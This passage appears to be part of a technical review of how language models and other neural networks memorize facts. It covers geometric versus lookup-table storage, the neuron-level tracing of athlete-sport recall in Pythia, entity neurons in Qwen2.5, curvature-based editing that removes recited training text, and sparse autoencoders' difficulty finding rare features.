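To see how local links can produce a map, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler network that scores pairs only by Φ(u) · Φ(v). It converged to the graph's leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every node, and these numbers change gradually from neighbour to neighbour. On a ring, two of the eigenvectors give each node's horizontal and vertical position on a circle.

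These slow patterns carry information about distant nodes. The adjacency matrix records which nodes are neighbours, and multiplying it by itself counts longer routes. On the 15-node ring, each multiplication scales the slowest non-constant pattern by 1.83 and a pattern that varies three times as fast by 0.62. After five multiplications, the ratio of the slow pattern to the fast one has grown by a factor of about 226. Patterns that flip sign from one node to the next also persist under repeated multiplication. Deeper networks sometimes learn these too, which puts neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together.

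This tendency toward slow patterns is called a spectral bias. In the simple network, training gradually shrank the fast-changing patterns and stopped once the slow ones fitted the data. This happened even when the vectors had 100 numbers, far more than these small graphs needed. The researchers support this account with experiments and an informal, partial proof.

The simple network can't use an ordinary lookup table, so studying it can't explain why a deeper network that could use one builds a map instead, and this remains unexplained. The outcome also depends on training. On a ring, larger random starting values and a low learning rate together produced a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, brought back a geometric arrangement.

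Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found much less geometry. They trained transformers to name a node's successor in 60-node graphs, and every model memorized its graph almost perfectly. They then measured the rank correlation between distances in the graph and distances between the nodes' vectors, where 1 would mean that both distances rank all pairs of nodes in the same order. The correlation was 0.04 for a chain, 0.33 for graphs with three links per node, and 0.63 for "small-world" graphs, which combine local links with a few random long-distance ones. They conclude that geometry appears only when the task and the graph make nodes hard to interchange.

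Reddy and colleagues also report 0.04 for a ring, but that number is weak evidence because their ring runs in one direction. A node's predecessor is 59 steps away even though the two are neighbors, so even a perfect circle would score zero over all ordered pairs. The chain doesn't have this problem, and they also trained models on links in both directions to check that direction didn't cause their results. Their chain shows at least that a network can memorize connected facts without arranging them into a map. Nobody has established which differences in the data or training explain the disagreement with Noroozizadeh and colleagues.

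### Which facts can share structure

The facts in all these graphs share entities, unlike random pairs. If 1,000 people each have a random ID number, the graph is 1,000 separate links with no route between them. A network could place each person's vector next to the right number, but the distances between different people would reflect nothing in the data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the lookup picture is enough for disjoint facts like these, and argue that the geometric picture is needed only when facts depend on each other.

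Facts about which sport an athlete plays fall in between, because many athletes play the same sport. A network might give all basketball players similar vectors, but it would still have to store each player's membership in that cluster separately.

Shared structure becomes more useful when each entity has several related facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies people with several attributes, such as a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, and finds that related entities get correlated vectors. The same mechanism extends to questions that combine facts, such as who someone's wife's mother is. Similarly, if a network places a player near his teammates, that one position can supply his team, city and sport.

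In that study, the structure is in the entities' own vectors. In real models it may appear only in the middle layers, especially for names made up of several tokens, so a researcher who checks only the token vectors could miss it and wrongly conclude that the model stores the facts as a lookup table.

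## Tracing factual recall in a trained language model

The Google DeepMind team's argument about pure memorization grew out of an experiment that largely failed. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B, an ordinary pretrained language model with 32 layers, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team chose facts because there are always more for a model to learn, so they expected the model to store them in superposition, and nobody knew how to reverse-engineer a computation in superposition. They located the lookup in the model but could not explain how it works.

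### Locating the lookup

Each prompt gave a completed example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The Google DeepMind team took several thousand baseball, basketball and American football players from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. These may include a few athletes whose sport the model only guessed, since a random choice among three sports is right a third of the time.

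To find the parts of the network that matter, the team swapped activations between prompts. For example, they ran the model on a prompt about Tim Duncan, a basketball player, but replaced one component's output with its output for George Brett, a baseball player. They then measured how far the answer moved towards baseball. Only a few components had much direct effect at the end of the sentence. These included some attention heads that mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name, so the model must already have computed the sport at that token.

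The most influential head is in layer 16. The team multiplied this head's weights by the model's output weights for the three sports to get a linear probe, which scores each sport by how far an activation points in a fixed direction. When they used this probe in place of the rest of the network, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The probe already identified the sport of about 90% of the athletes at layer 6.

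Next, the team removed whatever the lookup could do without. The model still did fairly well when it saw only a name, without the rest of the prompt. It also did fairly well when they replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, whereas removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. With both simplifications, the probe was right for 85% of athletes at layer 6 and for up to 94% at later layers. Recall therefore has roughly three stages:

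1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the tokens of the name together at the last one.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector that contains the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

For two-token names, the first stage roughly adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The team could therefore reduce the problem to a sum of two vectors, five MLP layers and a probe. This reduced model was right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

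The Google DeepMind team notes that the five layers still contain about 50,000 neurons. Athletes are a tiny part of what these neurons process. The layers have about 260 million weights, which could store about 500 million bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The sports of 1,500 athletes would take up about 2,400 of those bits, so there is little reason to expect many neurons that deal only with athletes.

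### Testing whether single neurons recognize names

Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to identify the basketball player, so the network has to combine them. A single neuron can do this by computing

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

A neuron can output 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. The Google DeepMind team hypothesized that many neurons work this way, and called this single-step detokenization. Under this hypothesis, each neuron responds to several names, and each name activates several neurons, which together output all the facts the model has stored about the person. The team tested three predictions of the hypothesis, and all three failed.

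Performance dropped significantly when the team cut the connections between pairs of the five layers, especially those from layer 2. This suggests that some neurons use the outputs of earlier layers instead of working directly from the name tokens. The evidence is weak on its own, because layer 2 might just change the name vectors in some fixed way that later layers rely on.

The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, since recognizing the name is the same task each time. The team collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his shirt number, his team and his film *Space Jam*. They replaced one neuron's output at a time with its average and recorded the effect on each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA (1984) and the year of an Olympic appearance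 (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

Finally, the neurons that supply the sport to the attention head should do the combining themselves. To test this, the team took a neuron's value for Michael Jordan, subtracted its average for other Michaels and its average for other Jordans, and added back its average for names with neither token. A neuron that computes the AND above scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that only adds up the tokens scores 0. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the score came from its own nonlinear function. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers must have done much of the combining. The team warned against relying too heavily on this result because the measurement is complex and involved many subjective choices.

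### Testing whether the network scrambles names first

The team's other hypothesis starts from a problem with adding name vectors. Suppose a neuron reads the sum directly and fires when its input exceeds a threshold t, with each token contributing a fixed amount. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the four tokens together contribute more than 2t. Swapping the surnames doesn't change that total, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, who may not play basketball.

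A network could avoid this by first hashing each name, which means converting it into a random-looking code so that names sharing a token no longer have similar vectors. Later layers would then look up the codes. This "hash and lookup" hypothesis did better than single-step detokenization, but its strict form also failed.

During pure hashing, probes should predict the sport no better than chance. The team trained probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames, even in layer 1, whereas pure hashing would process all names the same way.

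But the layers did scramble the names to some extent. If a layer only adds up contributions from the tokens, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLP layers were 60–70% of the way to breaking this pattern completely, significantly more than layers with random weights. So the network may do some hashing and some lookup in the same layers. The team found this weaker hypothesis extremely hard to refute, since it fits almost any mixture of results.

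One neuron did have a partly readable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 usually responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, scoring 89% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links", and "plays baseball" is the answer itself rather than a meaningful intermediate step. The neuron seems partly to strengthen an answer that earlier layers have already begun to produce.

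One experiment was inconclusive about whether this neuron used information specific to each player. The team removed everything from a player's activation that could be written as a combination of the other athletes' activations, and the neuron still separated baseball players from the rest better than chance. This seemed at first to be evidence of player-specific information, but the team later realized that the procedure can leave some shared information behind when activations are noisy.

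Nanda, who led this part of the work, considered the team to have "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal".

### Treating the lookup as a unit

Nanda and colleagues suggest thinking of the early layers as a "multi-token embedding", and they advise other researchers not to try to interpret how this lookup works internally. A language model already has a table that gives each token a vector, and nobody looks for an algorithm inside the table. The early layers similarly give a vector to each name made of several tokens. Researchers can still study what that vector contains and how later layers use it, which is where the team expected to find most of the computation that matters for safety.

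This advice works best if early layers do little besides local lookup. To check, the team compared activations computed from a full text with activations computed from only the last few tokens. In early layers the two were similar, but they differed somewhat even in layer 0, and the influence of more distant text grew gradually up to about layer 10. The differences were largest for punctuation and for words such as "and" or "of". So for ordinary text, the lookup is only approximately separate from the rest of the computation. The team also warned that they had studied only one kind of fact, and that the model might handle questions requiring several steps differently.

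They took the failure as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering an entire model, but not against interpretability in general.

### How partial answers add up

The later stages of recall proved easier to explain. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia 2.8B gets from a name's vector to an answer, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several mechanisms that each support the right answer but are usually too weak or too unspecific to produce it alone:

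- Subject heads read facts from the subject, here the Colosseum, whatever the question is. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads read the question and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the end of the sentence also promote many answers of the right type.

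The model adds these contributions together, and the right answer wins because it is the only one that fits both the subject and the question. Some invented scores show the principle:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A network can add 1 if the number is even, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5, instead of memorizing the multiples of 6. The total is positive only for multiples of 6. They speculate that models tend to use such sums because several simple circuits are easier to learn than one long one.

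Chughtai and colleagues drew their evidence from a small, handwritten set of facts and counted a fact as known if the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. They found similar mechanisms in other models, though preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) supports a similar conclusion with a test of a late MLP layer on 160 factual prompts. The layer's neurons could complete "300,000 km per" with "second", where the context leaves few options, but "Paris" ranked only 6,092nd as a completion for a prompt about France. The paper concludes that the layer mostly amplifies what the context already suggests rather than retrieving facts.

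This division of labour separates a rule that applies to every athlete from a list of facts about individual athletes. Choosing one of roughly 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits of information. If the words "plays the sport of" narrow the options to three equally likely sports, only 1.6 bits remain. The rule supplies the other 14 bits, and a researcher needs to explain it only once. The remaining 1.6 bits depend on the athlete and have to come from the lookup, which Chughtai and colleagues take as given.

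### Later attempts

Nanda later described the Pythia results as "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a more readable approximation. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, uses this approach on an 18-layer model and traces several prompts, including the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. Its diagrams show which readable features lead to the answer, but they describe the replacement rather than the original neurons, so they bypass the problem the Google DeepMind team set out to solve.

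*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the Pythia results. Yona and colleagues looked for single neurons that identify an entity. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in the brain a "grandmother cell", a cell that responds only to one's grandmother. For each of 200 popular entities, such as people and places, they searched Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name across different prompts. For 99% of the entities, that neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

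They then multiplied the neuron's output by negative numbers. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had this kind of selective effect. But reversing a neuron's output pushes the network in the opposite direction, which is more drastic than switching the neuron off, so the test doesn't show that the model needs the neuron.

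Yona and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, testing whether activating one neuron could substitute for an entity's name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity vector, and turned on the missing entity's neuron. Among 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was in its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, versus 1.8% when they turned on another entity's neuron. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which probably inflates the result.

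Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and foreign-language names for Paris also shared one, so Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons represent an entity rather than a particular spelling. Their published list suggests some exceptions, since "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" share a neuron, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". The measurements come from the last token of each name, so some of the neurons may simply recognize a word.

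In Pythia, by contrast, different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. The choice of model may explain much of this difference, and the Google DeepMind team may have picked an unusually difficult one. Yona and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects in most of the other models they tested. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) also found that circuits for factual recall are far more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia models of comparable size. Venkatesh attributes the concentration in Qwen2.5 to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computation, although the two families also differ in their training data.

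Even so, identifying an entity neuron only adds an entry to a list, because nothing about Obama explains why he corresponds to neuron 10,941 in layer 2. A model also can't have a separate neuron for everything it knows about, since the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have only about 114,000 neurons. Yona and colleagues tested only popular entities. They suggest that the neurons give access to facts stored elsewhere in a distributed form, but that part of the lookup remains unexplained.

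Other researchers have found interpretable components in weights or in small groups of neurons. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) splits the weights of GPT-2 small into simple components and examines two facts, the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. It identifies one component for "obe", one for "Bryant" and one for "Woods" in the first MLP layer. Suppressing these components made the model much less likely to name the right sport. Both parts of Bryant's name seem to carry information about basketball, so a model may not need to combine the tokens of a very famous athlete's name before it starts to recall the sport.

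With these components suppressed, GPT-2 still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. Chughtai and colleagues had predicted such an asymmetry because the pathway they found runs only from a subject to its attributes. If models need a separate pathway to get from an attribute to a subject, one fact can take up two entries in the list.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how a language model answers questions that require finding a city's state and then naming that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represent the intermediate steps, and changing their activity changes the answer. The state is a meaningful intermediate value because many cities share it, but the model still has to store which state each city is in and what each state's capital is.

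### Why the neuron-level search fell short

Nanda and colleagues think there was probably little to find, because the pairing of athletes with sports has hardly any structure that training could exploit. They also trained small networks to assign random labels to pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, even though the team knew all of their training data.

This is good evidence that arbitrary facts produce neurons without readable meanings, but not that the lookup has no organization. Someone who examined the neurons in Garcia and colleagues' hand-built MLPs one at a time would probably fail to interpret them too.

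The Google DeepMind team may therefore have been looking for the wrong kind of structure. Nanda acknowledged that the hypotheses they tested were specific and came largely from his gut feeling. The team had considered a network with one neuron per entity, but thought it too inefficient to be likely. The results from Qwen2.5-7B suggest that something partly like this occurs, at least for popular entities, which makes it harder to argue that there is nothing to find in language models generally. They don't show that Pythia contained the same structure. The team's worry about an endless series of ad hoc hypotheses still applies to the distributed part of the lookup.

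A commenter on the posts suggested another possibility, that networks, like people, link arbitrary facts to ones they have already learned. In base64, for example, "VA==" stands for the letter T. Someone could remember this by noticing that VA and T make VAT, short for value added tax. Each step in such a network might have a meaning, but the whole would look chaotic to a researcher who didn't know the links.

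The commenter offered no experiment to support this idea. The nine facts about Michael Jordan provide little support for it, since facts that depended on each other should share neurons, and only the two years did so to any noticeable degree. But the facts might depend on others outside the nine. One could test this by removing a fact from a network and checking whether apparently unrelated facts disappear with it. Overwriting the fact wouldn't be enough. When another reader proposed locating facts by editing them, Nanda replied that ROME, a well-known editing method, doesn't replace the old fact but inserts a "louder" one that drowns it out.

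## Removing memorized text from the weights and seeing what else fails

Researchers can delete memorized content in bulk, rather than tracing one fact through a network, and see which other abilities suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this at Goodfire with language models and image classifiers. In the language models, they mainly targeted recitation, where a model continues a passage from its training data word for word. Their method needs no list of passages to forget, apart from a small set for choosing its settings.

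### Splitting the weights by curvature

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights of a trained network move in a particular direction. If moving a distance s raises the loss by ½ × c × s², then c is the curvature. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.005 in a direction with curvature 1.

An exact table of curvatures has a row and a column for every weight, which is far too many for a language model. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which treats each weight matrix W separately. They run the model on a sample of text and record two things: the activations a that enter W, and the gradients g at its output, which show how the loss would respond to small changes there. Averaging over the sample gives

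A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

and the curvature for W is approximately G ⊗ A, which contains every product of an entry of G with an entry of A. A direction therefore scores highly if typical text activates it strongly and the loss is sensitive to what it produces.

The edit then has four steps:

1. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, which are the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. Call them vⱼ for A and uᵢ for G, with stretching factors (eigenvalues) μⱼ and λᵢ.
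2. Rewrite W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Each component reads one input direction and writes to one output direction.
3. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ, their approximate curvature.
4. Keep the highest-ranked components until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose A has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and G has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. If the threshold is 60% of the total curvature, only the first component is kept, because it accounts for 72% by itself. A 60% threshold can therefore delete far more than 40% of the components, in this case three of the four.

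### Why memorized text looks flat on average

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorized example is unusually sharp. A small change to the right weights makes the model lose the exact passage it stored. Deleting the flattest components therefore looks like the wrong way to remove memorized text.

The difference is that those studies measured the loss on one example at a time, while K-FAC averages over many. Suppose one direction helps with grammar in all of 1,000 passages and has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average curvature is 1. Another direction helps with only one memorized passage, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the other 999, so its average is 0.1. On the memorized passage, the second direction is a hundred times sharper than the grammar direction, but averaged across the data it is ten times flatter.

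Averaging dilutes the contribution of such directions by a factor of roughly the number of examples, as Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel in the average, but strictly nothing cancels, because no example contributes negative curvature to this kind of average.

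The argument works best for text that appears rarely. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, simulated training updates at successive checkpoints of Pythia models and compared them with the gradients of memorized passages. When a passage had at most five copies in the training data, updates from other text were on average almost perpendicular to its gradient, so they barely affected its memorization. Other text tended to push the weights away from memorizing passages with more copies, and the model seemed to need the repetition to retain them. These passages must share some weights with the rest of the data.

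### Recitation before and after the edit

The main language model was OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. Merullo and colleagues collected the K-FAC statistics from about 20 million tokens and edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They tested the edited model on training passages where the original model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of 512 historical quotations, which they had not used to set up any of the methods.

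They compared K-FAC with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method, learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a list of memorized passages and stays low on other text. Singular value decomposition (SVD) also splits a matrix into ranked components, but ranks them by their size in the matrix and needs no data.

| | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
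|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet did well on the kind of passage it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The 1-billion-parameter version of the model still recited 27.7% of the quotations after K-FAC, 57.0% after BalancedSubnet and 39.6% after SVD.

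The edited models also failed in different ways. After the BalancedSubnet edit, the model often repeated the word "measure" on memorized passages. After the K-FAC edit, it usually wrote something fluent but wrong, such as moving the Dursleys' house in the opening line of *Harry Potter* to London. The K-FAC-edited model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. This is consistent with the averaging argument, since a text with very many copies adds its curvature to the average many times.

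These results show that recitation depends heavily on components that the model can do without on most other text. They are weaker evidence that curvature is the best way to find those components, because SVD did about as well on the larger model. The components are also shared with other text. At one layer of the unedited model, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text, but both sets responded to both kinds. The K-FAC edit also raised perplexity by 20%, so some of what it deleted was useful.

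### Recovering the right label

With real text, it is hard to know what a model would have predicted if it hadn't memorized a passage. Merullo and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer to classify images, using random labels for 10% of the training images. Each of these images still has a correct label to compare with the model's prediction.

Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images and the correct label for 10.5%. Editing the MLPs in the first and last layers reduced the random labels to 3.5%, increased the correct ones to 66.5%, and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD removed just as many random labels, but recovered fewer correct ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images (67.8%).

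This is close to memorization with a rule of thumb. The network had learned a general rule for recognizing objects and stored the mislabelled images as exceptions. Deleting most of the exceptions let the rule apply to those images again.

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the test on small image classifiers, calculating each layer's curvature matrix exactly instead of using K-FAC. In one experiment they added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the training set. Keeping only the 45 directions of highest curvature in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on real images but less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on real images and on noise rose together as they restored directions, so no threshold separated the two.

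For mislabelled photographs, the result also depended on which data the researchers used to measure curvature. When they edited all layers at once, measuring curvature on correctly labelled data gave a clear separation, but measuring it on a sample that included the mislabelled images did not. The method therefore works best when someone already knows which examples are bad, which is rarely the case for a language model's training data.

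Deleting the nine directions most important for one noise image reduced accuracy on the noise images as a group from 100% to 75.6%. Deleting the nine most important for a real image left accuracy on the other real training images at 99.8%. Memorized examples may therefore share some storage even when their labels are random.

### From recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues then ran a range of standard tests on the edited OLMo-2 7B. The table shows scores before and after the K-FAC edit, and the share of the original score that each method preserved.

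| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Kept by K-FAC | Kept by BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% | 6% |
| Reciting quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% | 60% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% | 93% |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 63% | 73% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% | 90% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 68% | 97% |
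| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% | 97% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% | 98% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% | 93% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 86.3 | 85.4 | 99% | 99% |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 | 101% | 96% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% | 99% |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of TriviaQA. When the prompt included a source text, the model kept 95% of its score, so the edit left its ability to understand a question and find the answer mostly intact. It lost more of its score when it had to recall the answer from its weights.

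The gain on Boolean expressions, such as "not True and False", is about 12 more correct answers out of 250, so it is weak evidence that removing memories improves reasoning. The order of the tasks also does not fully match their labels. Working out whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point is labeled as reasoning, but the model kept only 88% of its score on that task, perhaps because it involves counting steps.

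Activations in the unedited model showed the same order. Memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA did, a science test on which the edited model kept nearly all of its score. Simple arithmetic problems activated those directions more strongly than ordinary text did.

### Common facts and rare facts

Removing memorized text harms closed-book fact recall less than recitation but more than reasoning, partly because some facts are much more common than others. On a set of 26 relations, such as a country's largest city, the model's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 64.4%. Accuracy on frequent relations changed by only a few points in either direction, but accuracy on companies' chief executives, among the rarest, fell by 78% relative to the original score. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier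 OLMo model with different training data.

But the name of a country's largest city is no easier to derive from a rule than the name of a chief executive. The facts that survived were common, but they still can't be compressed into a rule. Curvature measures how much a typical sample of text depends on a component, so a rule that applies to few texts can have curvature as low as that of a memorized list. Curvature therefore can't separate content that has to be listed from content with a short explanation.

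Bernstein and colleagues show how this happens in a linear model trained on partly wrong labels. The model has r useful features and d meaningless ones, each with a variance of 1, and it learns from n examples. A useful feature becomes hard to separate from the meaningless ones if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 2,500 meaningless features and n − r equal to 10,000, the threshold is 1.5. Deleting the low-curvature directions then removes weak useful features along with the memorized errors. Whether this improves predictions depends on how many labels are wrong, and when few are, the model predicts best with nothing deleted.

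### Arithmetic as specialized structure

Removing memorized text from the weights harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, although arithmetic follows exact rules. In a GSM8K problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* attributes most of the loss on mathematical tests to arithmetic errors like this one.

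The model might have memorized many sums. Merullo and colleagues also consider that arithmetic may use narrow, specialized machinery. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes what that could look like, reporting that several language models combine many simple rules. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the numbers. Each makes the model slightly more likely to answer 158. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorized table of sums.

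In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more unified mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. When the model adds 6 and 8, groups of neurons compute the remainders that the sum leaves when divided by different numbers, including 2, 5 and 10. For these three divisors, the remainders are 0, 4 and 4 (Goodfire, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*). Larger divisors help distinguish 14 from other numbers with the same remainders, such as 24. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August, and later layers turn 14 into February.

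In one layer, 28 neurons (0.2% of the total) do most of the layer's work on addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The test covered pairs of numbers from 1 to 100, so a few specialized neurons can replace much of a table of 10,000 sums.

The result shows that specialized mechanisms can follow a short rule, but it comes from a different model, so it doesn't identify what the edit removed from OLMo-2. Researchers could overlook such rule-following mechanisms if they treated everything in the low-curvature part of a network as a list of separate items.

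### Damage to precision and text that survives

The edit may also have made the network less precise without removing stored knowledge. Slightly distorted activations can make an exact sum or name wrong, but a model can often still answer a question about a passage. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by a similar amount and kept 90% of the GSM8K score, so a general loss of quality doesn't seem to explain the drop in arithmetic. But BalancedSubnet changed different weights, so a better control would delete equally large random components from the same three layers.

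The curvature estimates are approximate too. K-FAC ignores connections between layers and, as *AI Engram* (2026) notes, assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of the gradients at its output. The exact calculations by Bernstein and colleagues don't assume this independence, but they still ignore connections between layers. Studies also differ on where the memorized text sits. Eichin and colleagues found the strongest involvement in the lower layers of Pythia, whereas Merullo and colleagues got their best results from later layers of OLMo-2.

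Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorized text. When they varied where in a passage the prompt started, the K-FAC-edited model's average verbatim recitation grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Other editing methods also leave traces. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that changes what selected neurons write. Even among 256 requests where the edit achieved a relatively large share of its intended effect, a test with 21 outputs recovered the text in 43% of cases. A weight edit in a small experiment from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) cut the probability of recall from 0.98 to below 0.0001, but a probe of the model's activations identified the memorized sequences as well as before. Recognizing a sequence takes much less information than reproducing it, so the probe doesn't show that the whole text survived.

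Retraining could help tell deleted facts from hidden ones. Researchers could teach the edited model half of the arbitrary facts it had lost, then test it on the other half. Arbitrary facts can't be inferred from one another, so if the model also recovered the untaught half, the information must still have been in the weights.

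## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn from a sample of activations and can miss features that rarely appear in it, because a latent for a rare feature does little to reduce the training loss. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah conjectured that the vast majority of a large model's features may be too rare for current SAEs to find.

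### Features too rare to find

Olah's team trained an SAE that found 13 million features in Claude. Some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods had their own features, but Claude could also recall small coffee shops in the city and answer questions about which streets intersect. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, so there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Some might be "memorization features", which could be numerous and extremely rare.

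Olah compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but can detect by its influence. The conjecture is informal, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the posts in that issue like thoughts a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

In an earlier Anthropic paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents, and looked for latents that stood for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Engels and colleagues report that the dictionaries were more likely to have learned concepts that occurred more often. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites another result from the same paper. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

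Rarity is an obstacle because a rare feature may be active on few or none of the training tokens. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the feature for a coffee shop is active on one token in a billion. Two of the training protocols that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists use 500 million tokens per dictionary. The feature would have a 61% chance of never being active in that much text, and one or two activations would hardly be enough to learn a latent for it.

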